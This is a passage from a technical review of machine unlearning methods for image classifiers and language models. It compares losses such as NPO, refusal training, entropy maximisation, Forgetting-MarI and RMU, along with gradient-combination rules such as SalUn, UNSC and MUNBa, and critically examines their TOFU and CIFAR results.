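The first test uses single numbers. The numbers to retain are spread evenly between −3 and 3, and the numbers to forget cluster around zero. At first, a small network's outputs show this cluster. Training on the marginal objective flattens the cluster, so the outputs for both sets follow the even spread. Two methods based on gradient ascent also remove the cluster, but they push the forgotten numbers towards the edges of the range because their losses don't specify where those numbers should go.

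In the second test, a small convolutional network had to forget 99.5% of MNIST's training images of the digit 3. Xu and Strohmer's curves show that their method's accuracy on the forgotten digits stayed closest to the retrained model's across several settings. With the two gradient-ascent methods, accuracy either changed too little or fell towards chance.

The stopping rules contributed to this difference. The marginal method could stop once its estimate of the mutual information had fallen by 15%. Of the other two methods, one stopped early only when accuracy on the forgotten digits was within two points of chance, and the second ran for all 30 epochs.

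The MNIST test also doesn't establish the guarantee, because it replaces the mutual information with a proxy that compares only the average class probabilities on the two sets. Suppose a model is certain of "cat" for half the retained images and certain of "dog" for the rest, but gives every forget image 50% for each. The averages are identical, so the proxy is zero, even though a single output is enough to tell which set an image came from. The proxy never exceeds the true mutual information, so it can't provide the upper limit that the guarantee needs. Forgetting-MarI applies the same principle to language models.

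### What each method counts as forgotten

The table compares the positions or outputs that each method aims for. The first row shows what retraining tends to produce.

| Method | Labels needed | Cats, after forgetting the whole class | One cat from a random forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Retain set | Mostly among similar classes, such as dogs | Among the other cats, often with less confidence |
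| LAF | None | Away from their old positions, with no set destination | Away from its old position |
| Added map | None | At the mean of all representations | Almost where it was |
| Zero-shot map | Class counts | At the mean of the class prototypes | Closer to the mean of the prototypes |
| Marginal unlearning | Retain set | Outputs distributed like those on the other classes | Outputs distributed like those on retained images |

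For class forgetting, marginal unlearning implies spreading the cats over the remaining classes in the same proportions as the retained data, not mostly among the dogs. LAF and the two maps aren't designed to move cats toward the dogs either, though a cat that leaves its own cluster may well end up there.

The definitions disagree more clearly when the forget set is random. A network that has memorised its whole training set is equally confident on retained and forget images, and both sets contain the same mix of classes, so it passes the marginal test before any unlearning. A retrained model is usually less confident on the forget images than on the ones it trained on, so it does worse on this test than the untouched network. A membership attack that compares forget images with unseen ones would instead rank the retrained model higher. Unlike LoTUS and FaLW, which use labels, none of the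 methods here uses the model's behaviour on unseen images as its target.

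## What do pseudo-labels and label-free losses become in language models?

Someone has to label an image, but text supplies its own labels. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its label at each position is the next token. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁, …, y_T, training minimises

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term is an ordinary classification loss in which the classes are the vocabulary's tens of thousands of tokens. The gradient at the logits is still p − y.

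A language model's training labels are the next tokens in the text, so anyone who has the text also has its labels, whereas images can lack them. "Label-free" here means that the loss doesn't use the forget text's next tokens as targets, although the model may still take that text as input.

| Approach | Image classifier | Language model | Loss refers to the forget text's next tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
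| Pseudo-labels | A wrong class | A refusal, a substitute answer or a generic continuation | No |
| Uniform soft target | Equal probability for every class | Maximum entropy over the vocabulary | No |
| Adjusted soft target | Original output without the true class | Original output with the true token's logit lowered | Yes |
| Representations | Move the forgotten images' representations | Steer the hidden states | No |
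| Marginal unlearning | Match outputs on retained and full data | The same, for next-token predictions | No |
| Gradient ascent and its variants | Lower the true class's probability | Lower the original text's probability | Yes |

### Why the image setting doesn't carry over

An image classifier chooses among a few fixed answers, one of which is correct, whereas a fact in a text can be worded in many ways, and most of the tokens around it aren't sensitive. A model that should forget that an author's father was a civil engineer still has to know that "worked as" often precedes "a". Training it on random wrong tokens at every position would damage its grammar along with its memory of the fact.

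The retrained model is also usually unavailable, because retraining a large language model costs too much for most researchers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, add that it's hard to find everything about a person in a huge training corpus, so the retain set is uncertain too.

The benchmark TOFU avoids this problem by using 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. As *KUDA* (2026) describes, researchers fine-tune a language model on all the authors to create the model that must forget. They fine-tune the same starting model on only the retained authors to create a stand-in for the retrained model.

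Yuan and colleagues found that this stand-in makes up answers to questions about authors absent from its training data. GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers on the forget set to be hallucinations. A model that matched the retrained model would therefore invent facts about the person who asked to be forgotten. Yuan and colleagues prefer a model that avoids the subject or says it doesn't know, which is a different goal from behaving as if the data had never been used.

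### Refusals and substitute answers

Eldan and Russinovich's *Who's Harry Potter?*, an early method, used rewritten text as pseudo-labels. *Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as replacing sensitive names with placeholders and training the model on the result. For example, if "Hermione" becomes "the girl", the model learns a generic continuation where it used to produce the name.

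Yuan and colleagues describe a simpler method, IDK, which pairs each forget question with a random refusal from a list of 100, such as "I don't know". The trained model tends to also refuse questions about retained authors, which look much like the forget questions. Training on the retained answers doesn't prevent this, because it keeps those answers probable without directly making refusals less probable. Yuan and colleagues therefore add an answer-preservation loss, which penalises refusals to retained questions when they are too probable relative to the correct answers.

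Negative preference optimisation (NPO) needs no substitute answer. It lowers the probability of the original answer y, so it isn't label-free. If r is that probability divided by its value before unlearning, the loss is

L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of log p(y|x) multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This weight is 1 at the start, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.02 once each token of a 40-token answer has become about three times less likely, so NPO slows down while gradient ascent would continue.

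The review *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that NPO achieves statistically significant forgetting at all three of TOFU's forget-set sizes. NPO did badly when Yuan and colleagues removed 1% of the authors at a time, because each round used the previous unlearned model as the new reference. Keeping the original model as the reference stabilised NPO, but the developer then has to store a model that still contains all the information meant to be removed.

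A more careful way to build substitute answers is D2F, which Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple to Forget*, proposed:

1. A language model splits the original answer into separate facts.
2. A verifier finds the smallest set of facts whose removal stops the answer from disclosing anything sensitive.
3. The model writes a new answer from the remaining facts.
4. Training makes the new answer more likely than the original one, with extra weight on the sensitive words. Two further terms protect the retained data.

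Step 4 uses the original answer, so only the first answer in each preference pair is a pseudo-label. As printed, the loss also has a list of facts in the model's input with the question, but a user wouldn't supply that list.

Cong and colleagues compared D2F with simple redaction on TOFU, using a forgetting rate that measures how often the model withholds the targeted facts. Training on answers with the sensitive words replaced by "[REDACTED]" gave a rate of 0.63. Training the model to prefer these redacted answers to the originals raised it to 0.81, and D2F reached 0.89. ReLearn, which trains on substitute facts without lowering the probability of the originals, reached 0.92. A model can therefore forget well without being trained against the original answers, though ReLearn preserved less of the knowledge the model was meant to keep (0.82, against 0.92 for D2F).

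Another test suggests that D2F may not depend heavily on finding the right facts. When Cong and colleagues deliberately marked harmless words as sensitive, the forgetting rate fell only from 0.89 to 0.78. Much of the forgetting may come from making the whole original answer less likely.

They also estimated the mutual information between the models' outputs and each of two kinds of content. Ideally, only the values in the first column of the table would fall.

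| Method | Sensitive, forget set | Sensitive, retain set | Other, forget set | Other, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Refusals preferred to originals (DPO) | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| ReLearn | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| D2F | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

D2F leaves more sensitive information in the model than ReLearn, NPO or gradient ascent, but it preserves far more of the other information. Cong and colleagues call mutual information intractable to compute for large language models, so these comparisons rely on estimates, and small differences between them mean little.

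### Soft targets over a vocabulary

Entropy maximisation is the text version of the uniform target. At each token, including those in the question, Yuan and colleagues minimise KL(p‖u), where p is the model's prediction and u gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This is equivalent to maximising the entropy H(p).

The order of p and u matters. With KL(u‖p), the gradient at the logit of token i would be pᵢ − 1/K. With KL(p‖u), it is

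pᵢ (log pᵢ + H)

If a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly, the gradient of entropy maximisation at that token's logit is about 0.15, compared with 0.99 for the other order of the KL divergence. At a probability of 0.9999, it is only 0.002. Entropy maximisation therefore gives its weakest signal on the text that the model has memorised best. Gradient ascent has the same problem, and its signal there is even weaker.

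*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) raises entropy only among the most probable tokens, since the thousands of improbable ones hardly affect the output but take up most of the computation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) instead lowers entropy on the forget set, because if the model's answers vary a lot, someone who asks often enough may eventually get the right one.

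A uniform target treats "the" and a person's birthplace alike. The original model can provide more selective targets. Adjusted-logit distillation lowers that model's logit for the next token in the original text and trains on the resulting distribution. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) includes this method among its baselines as UNDIAL. If the original model gives the next token a probability of 0.90 and two other tokens 0.07 and 0.03, lowering the first logit by 5 gives a target of about 0.06, 0.66 and 0.28. Lowering it without limit gives the target that DELETE uses for images. Like DELETE, this method needs the original label to determine which logit to lower.

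*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with Attention Smoothing Unlearning (ASU). A language model uses attention to weigh the earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. ASU divides the attention scores by a temperature τ above 1, which makes the weights more even, and uses the resulting model as a teacher on the forget set. In a test on TOFU, raising τ made factual tokens much less likely but affected grammatical ones less, so the teacher can still write a sentence after it has lost the fact.

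### Refusals and entropy compared on TOFU

Zare Zade and colleagues compared these losses on TOFU. Each cell gives utility, then forgetting, both out of 100. Utility covers retained authors, real authors and general facts. All the methods also train on retained answers, one of them through the answer-preservation loss.

| Forgetting loss | 1% of authors | 10% of authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8, 3.1 | 75.9, 3.2 |
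| Refusals (IDK) | 66.9, 61.0 | 5.3, 58.8 |
| Refusals with answer preservation | 75.7, 60.3 | 74.2, 61.3 |
| Refusals preferred to originals (DPO) | 75.7, 42.9 | 0.0, 74.3 |
| NPO | 64.1, 71.1 | 56.6, 73.0 |
| Entropy maximisation | 72.5, 75.0 | 73.4, 46.0 |
| ASU | 76.8, 82.2 | 73.8, 78.7 |

Zare Zade and colleagues found that when the model must forget 10% of the authors, plain refusals destroy its usefulness, while entropy maximisation preserves it but forgets less. Yuan and colleagues had found that, among the methods they compared that don't specify an answer, entropy maximisation forgot the most. The scoring may explain the disagreement, because Zare Zade and colleagues' forgetting score includes the variety of words in the output, so repetitive nonsense lowers it. Yuan and colleagues' score doesn't include variety.

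Neither score measures the distance from a retrained model. TOFU's stand-in for such a model reproduces about 41% of the words of the true answers in the right order, partly because the questions and answers share words, so a model that matched it exactly wouldn't get the best score. Zare Zade and colleagues' printed formula also gives a score of zero to a model that assigns equal probability to right and wrong answers, even though this is the ideal result, so their code presumably differs.

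Entropy maximisation also did well outside TOFU. Yuan and colleagues made Llama-3-8B forget 20 real people and measured its utility on questions about 20 others. Utility fell from 0.61 to 0.49 with entropy maximisation, 0.21 with NPO and zero with plain refusals. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 51% to 49% with entropy maximisation, 0% with NPO and 25% with plain refusals.

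### Forgetting-MarI

Xu and colleagues apply marginal unlearning to text. They define marginal information as the effect that adding the forget set to the retain set has on the model's predictions. For example, if a developer may use a *Washington Post* article but not a *New York Times* article about the same event, the model should lose the phrasing and content found only in the *Times* but keep the facts that both articles report.

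Forgetting-MarI estimates this effect from small batches of text:

1. Run the model on a batch of retained text and a batch of forget text.
2. At each position t, average the predicted next-token distributions over the retained batch to get pᵣ, and over both batches together to get p_d.
3. As in the image version, let a fair coin Z decide between the two, here by drawing a token from pᵣ or p_d. Compute how much information the token and its position give about the coin.

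With m as the average of the two distributions, this mutual information is

I = (1/T) Σₜ [½ KL(p_d‖m) + ½ KL(pᵣ‖m)]

The full loss is

(1 − γ) · KL(pᵣ ‖ original pᵣ) + γ · I

where "original pᵣ" is the original model's average prediction on the retained text. The loss never uses the actual next token as a target, even on retained text, whereas the image version needed retained labels.

Xu and colleagues prove that nobody can guess the coin from the token and its position with an accuracy above

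1 − H₂⁻¹(1 − I)

Here H₂ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event in bits, and its inverse takes values between 0 and ½. If I is 0.01 bits, the limit is about 56%. The guarantee is weak for small forget sets, as it is for images. If the forget text makes up 10% of the mixture, accuracy can't exceed 55% even when the model predicts completely different tokens on that text.

A second theorem concerns detectors that look for suspiciously low loss on a text. It compares the loss on the forget text's tokens in two cases: when the model reads their own preceding text, and when it reads retained text instead. The difference is at most

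2√2 · √I / (q(1 − α))

where α is the retained share of the mixture and q is the lowest probability the model gives any of these tokens in either case. With q = 0.001 and α = 0.5, I would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to guarantee a difference under 0.1. The condition is also odd as a goal, because a retrained model would normally predict a sentence better from its own beginning than from an unrelated one.

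By default, the experiments use a pooled loss, which also averages over all positions, because the position-by-position version was noisy on varied text. Pooling throws away word order. Suppose the forget text is "the dog bit the man" and the retained text is "the man bit the dog". A model that recites both perfectly has the same average prediction on each, so the pooled loss is zero even though the model has forgotten nothing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled loss gives no general guarantee for whole sequences. It does limit how much more often the model predicts a particular word, such as "Hermione", on forget text than on retained text.

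In the experiments, next-token accuracy on the forget text nonetheless fell along with the loss. Small batches rarely contain the same mix of words, so reducing the loss probably also makes memorised predictions less certain.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on a Harry Potter book and then removed the sentences about Hermione, Snape and Ron in turn. The table shows next-token accuracy after all three deletions and perplexity on WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia articles. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

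| Method | Hermione | Snape | Ron | Retained text | Another book in the series | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting-MarI | 13.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 60.4% | 34.9% | 38.5 |
| Gradient ascent, matching original outputs on retained text | 9.6% | 14.7% | 7.1% | 49.3% | 28.9% | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Gradient ascent, training on retained text | 10.7% | 15.8% | 16.0% | 78.2% | 31.7% | 61,550 |
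| DPO | 42.0% | 46.0% | 50.4% | 79.9% | 33.4% | 40.3 |

Forgetting-MarI clearly does the least damage among the methods that forget. But the resulting model predicts the deleted sentences much less accurately than a book it was never fine-tuned on (about 15% against 35%). A retrained model would probably predict both about equally well, so this looks like over-forgetting, which marginal unlearning is supposed to prevent. The same test with Llama-3.2-1B on *Careless People*, a memoir published after the model's release, shows no such gap, with accuracy of 28% to 34% on the deleted parts and 25% on unrelated text.

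For single deletions, Forgetting-MarI closely matched a model fine-tuned only on the retained text, both in accuracy and under a detector that examines a text's least likely tokens. However, Xu and colleagues report each method at its best setting and epoch, which would be harder for a developer to choose without a retrained model. In their tests, Forgetting-MarI was less sensitive to this choice than the other methods.

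### Steering hidden states

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states of forget text at a chosen layer towards a random direction and keeps those of retained text close to where they were, without specifying any output. This makes it similar to Label-Agnostic Forgetting, but RMU doesn't use autoencoders.

RMU's results can be unstable in ways that forgetting and retention scores don't show. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, ran RMU twice on a benchmark of news articles and traced a smooth path between the two sets of weights. Models along the path had similar forgetting and retention scores, but their privacy-leakage scores varied between −100 and +100.

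*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) argues that unlearning can suppress an output while the knowledge remains in the hidden states. A language model computes its logits by multiplying the final hidden state by a matrix W. If moving the hidden state in some direction v adds the same amount to every logit, softmax cancels the change. Information stored along v then has no effect on the output but can still be read from the hidden state.

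Their theorem puts a lower bound on the information in the hidden state and an upper bound on the information in the output. But its assumptions contradict each other for an ordinary network. They require part of the hidden state to vary randomly and independently of the input, but the input completely determines the hidden state. The simpler argument about v still shows that hidden knowledge is possible, but only experiments can show whether unlearning methods leave knowledge in the hidden state.

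Reisizadeh and colleagues tested whether an unlearned model's hidden states still contain the forgotten answers by training a new output layer, or probe, on the hidden states at each layer. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the other 20%. In one example, a model unlearned with NPO answered "2004" to a question about a stag party, but a probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks, probes usually recovered more forgotten information than the models' own outputs did. RMU leaked less than NPO on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, but more when probes generated free text.

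These comparisons include the original model but not a retrained one. On TOFU, the probe's training questions may be about the same authors as the test questions, so the probe could learn something about an author from them. The probe results therefore don't show exactly how much knowledge survived unlearning.

The proposed fix, PARS, trains the probes and the model against each other. The probes learn to recover the forget text from several layers, and the model is trained to prevent this while minimising the NPO loss and an ordinary retain loss. PARS is not label-free, because both NPO and the probes use the original tokens.

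The table shows results on TOFU. The single-answer score is the percentage of answers that imply the true answer, and the second column shows leakage over 64 sampled answers. Relearning means fine-tuning the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set.

| Method | Single answer | 64 samples | Single answer after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 84.3 | – |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 |
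| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 |

PARS is better than NPO on the first two measures and equal to it after relearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues claim perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 samples, but by their figures leakage is only about 13% lower than in the original model. On the news benchmark, they claim 61% less word-for-word recall after relearning than the best-known defence, but the difference between the scores (26.8 against 41.3) is 35%.

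The reported membership score for PARS on TOFU is −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. The paper treats lower scores as better, but without a retrained model's score for comparison, such an extreme value could equally be a sign of over-forgetting.

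## How can a forgetting loss be combined with one that protects retained data?

Many of the methods so far, including most versions of random relabelling, train on a forgetting loss and a retain loss together. The simplest way to combine the two is to add them with fixed weights, but training on this sum can still harm the model's performance on the retained data.

### Why the two losses collide

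Suppose a model has two weights. The gradient of the forgetting loss is g_f = (5, 0) and the gradient of the retain loss is g_r = (−0.6, 0.8), so their sum is (4.4, 0.8). To first order, a descent step along this sum with learning rate η lowers each loss by η times the dot product of its own gradient with the sum. For the retain loss, this product is −0.6 × 4.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = −2. The retain loss therefore rises by 2η, even though its gradient is included in the sum, while the forgetting loss falls by 22η.

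This happens because the two gradients conflict and because the forget gradient is five times as long as the other, so it dominates their sum. Gradients conflict when their dot product is negative (here it is −3), which means that a small gradient step on one loss raises the other.

Subtracting the conflicting part of the forget gradient solves the problem:

g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r = (5, 0) + 3 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.4)

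The dot product of this direction with g_r is zero, so a small step leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. The forgetting loss still falls by 16η.

A weighted sum with a retain weight of 3 gives the same direction. With a retain weight of λ, the retain loss changes by η(3 − λ) and the forgetting loss by −η(25 − 3λ), so any weight between 3 and about 8.3 lowers both. These limits change from batch to batch, so a weight chosen in advance may fall outside them.

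*MUNBa* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) measured the gradients of the retain loss, weighted by 1, and the forgetting loss, weighted by 0.1, while a model was forgetting individual CIFAR-10 examples. The two gradients often conflicted, and the combined update often conflicted with the retain gradient. One weighted gradient was often much longer than the other.

How much forgetting conflicts with retention depends on the task. Cai and colleagues compared the gradients of the ordinary loss on the forget and retain sets. The two gradients pointed in at least somewhat similar directions in every setting they measured, so gradient ascent on the forget set works against retention. The similarity was low when forgetting a class but high when forgetting a random 10% of the images or authors from TOFU. This makes sense because randomly chosen examples closely resemble the ones that remain.

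### Restricting which weights change

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, keep the sum of losses but freeze part of the network:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set for every weight of the original model.
2. Select the weights with the largest absolute gradients, typically half of them.
3. Train only these weights, using random wrong labels for the forget set and true labels for the retain set.

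They argue that large networks are partly modular, so changing the weights that matter most for the forget set should leave other abilities intact. But the forgetting and retain objectives can still conflict on the selected weights. In the example, SalUn would select the first weight, where the forget gradient is 5, and freeze the second, where it is 0. The step becomes (4.4, 0), which raises the retain loss by 2.64η instead of 2η.

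SalUn nevertheless comes much closer to retraining than plain random relabelling in several comparisons. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a ResNet-18 that had to forget a random 10% of its training data. The Average Gap from retraining was 1.15 points for SalUn and 7.15 for random relabelling on CIFAR-10, and 7.5 and 20.2 points on CIFAR-100. Most of the CIFAR-10 difference comes from the membership attack, which classified 12.9% of the forget set as unseen after retraining, 14.4% after SalUn and 37.4% after random relabelling.

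Fan and colleagues also claim a 0.2% gap from retraining on CIFAR-10. This figure probably refers only to forget accuracy when the model must forget half the data. In the *BARRIER* tables, SalUn's forget accuracy in that setting is within 0.16 points of the retrained model's, but its retain accuracy is 5.7 points lower than the retrained model's.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* tests whether the choice of weights explains SalUn's effect. It compares SalUn's selection with a random selection of the same size and with no selection, keeping the losses, learning rate and number of epochs the same. The experiments removed each of ten classes from a ResNet-18, with three random seeds per class.

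All three versions reduced forget accuracy to 0%. The study then measured how easily an attacker with only five example images could recognise the forgotten class from the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, the attack recognised 93.2% of the class's images with SalUn's selection, 93.9% with a random selection and 93.6% with none, compared with 41.5% for the retrained model. The three versions were statistically equivalent within a margin of five points. On CIFAR-100, the attack's results were too noisy to show whether the versions were equivalent, but they were equivalent when tested with a linear classifier trained on the features.

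The study's explanation is that about 92% of the squared forget gradient on CIFAR-10 was already in the late layers before any selection, so all three versions mostly changed the same part of the network. SalUn's selections were also barely specific to the forgotten class. The overlap between two selections, measured as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either, is about 0.33 for two random halves of a network. It was 0.40 between SalUn's selections for different classes, and also 0.40 between its selections for a forgotten class and for the retained data.

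These results are strong evidence against the idea that SalUn finds where a class is stored. They don't explain SalUn's advantage when forgetting random examples, because the study tested only class forgetting and didn't compare outputs on random examples with those of a retrained model.

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for such selections. If the forget and retain gradients for a weight are 0.7 and −0.6, their sum is 0.1, but any change to that weight lowers one loss and raises the other. Skipping weights with a small combined gradient therefore avoids some conflicts. However, this argument supports a different rule from SalUn's, which ranks weights by the forget gradient alone and might well select this weight because that gradient is 0.7.

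Their own method applies the idea to directions instead of single weights. At each step, it splits each layer's combined gradient into perpendicular components, called singular directions, and drops the weakest. When forgetting 10% of CIFAR-10, it had an Average Gap of 1.10 points over five seeds, compared with 1.21 for SalUn, a statistically significant but tiny improvement.

### Removing the part that harms retained data

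UNSC restricts the direction of the update, while its forgetting loss uses the runner-up class as the pseudo-label. Chen and colleagues find the permitted directions before unlearning begins:

1. Feed 256 images of each class through the original model and record the inputs to every layer.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of these inputs for each class.
3. For an image from the class to be forgotten, merge the directions of all the other classes, keeping enough to cover about 97% of their total strength or more.
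4. During training, remove the part of each layer's gradient that lies along those directions.

The remaining directions form the null space of the retained inputs. A layer multiplies its input r by its weights W, so an update ΔW with ΔW · r = 0 doesn't change the output for r. If all retained inputs are multiples of (1, 0) and a forget input is (0.6, 0.8), projection allows only the second weight to change. Raising that weight by 1 adds 0.8 to the output for the forget input and leaves every retained output unchanged.

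UNSC's main theorem is that the retain loss stays approximately the same. The proof expands the loss around the original weights, shows that the first-order term is zero, and drops the higher-order terms by assuming the update is small. If the projection were exact, an update of any size would preserve the network's outputs on retained data. The first layer's outputs on that data wouldn't change, so the second layer would receive the same inputs as before, and so on to the end of the network.

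In practice the projection is approximate, because UNSC discards the weaker directions and estimates the others from a sample of images. It also protects only classes with no images in the forget set. If the forget set contains some of the cat images, the projection doesn't protect the remaining ones, so the theorem doesn't cover random forgetting.

The experiments removed ten classes from CIFAR-100 and one class from each of the other datasets. The table shows test accuracy on the retained classes.

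| Model | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 95.5% | 92.1% | 75.4% |
| Retrained | 95.2% | 95.6% | 93.2% | 75.8% |
| UNSC | 95.2% | 95.7% | 92.8% | 76.2% |
| Fisher Forgetting | 95.1% | 95.7% | 92.5% | 49.2% |
| SalUn | 91.1% | 78.8% | 88.9% | 41.9% |

UNSC's accuracy on the forgotten classes was at most 1.8%, an excellent result for class forgetting, although Fisher Forgetting did about as well on the three datasets with ten classes. UNSC was also more accurate than the original model on the retained classes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its pseudo-labels. Much of this gain probably comes from having fewer classes to confuse, since the retrained model improved too.

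The projection's own contribution is less clear. In an ablation on FashionMNIST, adding it to random labels raised accuracy on retained data from 86.3% to 93.3%. But the main comparison on the same dataset gives 91.5% for random labels without projection, which would make the gain about two points instead of seven.

Cai and colleagues use the simpler projection from the two-weight example, which protects only the average retain loss, so some retained examples can get worse if others improve. They prove that a projected step of length ρ changes the retain loss by at most Mρ²/2, where M bounds the curvature of the loss. Their method takes a trial step in the projected direction, evaluates the retain gradient there, and combines the resulting correction with a larger forgetting step in the same direction. They report the smallest accuracy gap from retraining on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet,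 for both class and random forgetting.

### Bargaining over the update

MUNBa treats forgetting and retention as two players in a bargaining game. Each player's gain from an update g is the dot product of g with that player's gradient. Nash's solution to such games maximises the product of the gains, or equivalently

log(g_f · g) + log(g_r · g)

with a limit on the length of g. Wu and Harandi derive a closed-form solution, g = α_f g_f + α_r g_r. If φ is the angle between the gradients, their weights simplify to

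α_f = 1 / (‖g_f‖ √(1 + cos φ)) and α_r = 1 / (‖g_r‖ √(1 + cos φ))

MUNBa therefore scales both gradients to the same length and adds them. In the example, this gives (1, 0) + (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.8), up to a constant factor. A step against this direction lowers both losses.

The equal scaling prevents either gradient from dominating, but it also gives a tiny, noisy forget gradient as much influence as a large retain gradient. The full update always has length √2, so with a fixed learning rate the steps don't shrink as training goes on. Wu and Harandi prove that neither loss rises if the learning rate is small enough, but the rate they require approaches zero as the gradients become exact opposites. Their printed algorithm uses one fixed rate and estimates the gradients from small batches, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the algorithm never raises a loss.

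### Aligning outputs with those for unseen data

Reference-Aligned UnLearning (RAUL) changes both the forgetting loss and how it is combined with the retain loss (Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*). It trains the model's outputs on forget examples towards either a uniform distribution or the model's average output on held-out images. The uniform version is entropy maximisation. Its loss lies between 0 and log K for K classes, so unlike the loss in gradient ascent, it can't grow without limit.

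The two targets are similar if the held-out images cover ten classes equally and the model classifies most of them correctly, because its average output is then about 0.1 for each class. Neither target favours an image's true class, though the retrained model in this experiment classified 94.3% of the forget set correctly.

RAUL combines the gradients by Jacobian descent, which computes a common direction from the separate gradients. Its rule, UPGrad, removes the conflicting part from each gradient and averages the results. In the example, the forget gradient becomes (3.2, 2.4), the retain gradient becomes (0, 0.8), and their average is (1.6, 1.6).

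The table compares the rules on the two-weight example, using steps of length 1. Each rule amounts to a weighted sum, and all except the plain sum recompute the weights at every step.

| Rule | Retain weight relative to forget weight | Change in forgetting loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | −4.92 | +0.45 |
| Projection | 3 | −4.00 | 0 |
| UPGrad | 3.6 | −3.54 | −0.14 |
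| MUNBa | 5 | −2.24 | −0.45 |

MUNBa and RAUL are both designed to reach a Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted average of the two losses' gradients is zero, so no small step improves both losses to first order. Reaching such a point is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model that fits the retained data perfectly has a retain gradient of zero and is therefore Pareto-stationary before any unlearning.

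RAUL's best version had an Average Gap of 2.23 points when used to remove 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18. Khosrowshahli and colleagues report a gap of 8.72 points for SalUn, but its accuracies varied by about 15 points between runs. On the same task, with a nearly identical retrained model, SalUn's gap was 1.15 points in the *BARRIER* tables and 1.21 in Bai and colleagues' experiments. RAUL's lead therefore seems to come from poorly tuned baselines.

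Its results for forgetting half the data are even harder to interpret, because the retrained model used as the standard of comparison looks undertrained. That model's test accuracy was only 79.7%, compared with 90.7% in Bai and colleagues' version of the experiment.

### What does forgetting cost?

*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents Hardness-Aware Multi-Objective Unlearning (HAMU), which minimises the harm to retained data at each step while requiring a minimum amount of forgetting. The developer sets this minimum, Q, and the ordinary loss on the forget set must rise by at least Q in a step of length at most R.

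Here g_f is the gradient of that ordinary loss, which training has to increase, so the example's forget gradient becomes (−5, 0). The hardness κ is the dot product of the two gradients, which is now +3. A larger κ means that the forget and retain sets pull the weights in more similar directions. The smallest possible change in the retain loss is

κQ / ‖g_f‖² − ‖g_r⊥‖ · √(R² − Q² / ‖g_f‖²)

where g_r⊥ is the part of the retain gradient perpendicular to g_f, here (0, 0.8). The formula applies unless descending the retain loss alone already raises the forget loss by Q, in which case HAMU simply does that. For R = 1, the example gives:

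| Required rise in forget loss, Q | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 4.5 | +0.19 |
| 5 | +0.60 |

The projected step corresponds to Q = 4, the most forgetting available without harming the retained data. Beyond that point the cost climbs quickly.

HAMU can show a developer when damage to the retained data is unavoidable, but that depends on the chosen forgetting speed. In the example, lowering Q from 4.5 to 4 removes the damage. Every forgetting step harms the retained data to first order only if the forget and retain gradients point in exactly the same direction, as they do when the two sets are identical. The formula covers one small step and doesn't predict the total damage. HAMU requires the forget loss to rise at each step, so it has no built-in mechanism for stopping at the retrained model's level.

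### How much does the choice of forgetting loss matter?

BARRIER makes it possible to compare forgetting losses under the same protection. It replaces the retain loss with a penalty on changes to a layer's response:

1. Record the layer's activations on the forget set and find the main directions in which they vary.
2. In each direction, mark the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles as the forget region. Mark the ranges on either side as protected.
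3. Use interval arithmetic, which computes with whole ranges of numbers, to bound how far a weight update could change the response anywhere in the protected ranges.
4. Add this bound to the forgetting loss, along with penalties on shifts that affect all activations and on changes in the other directions.

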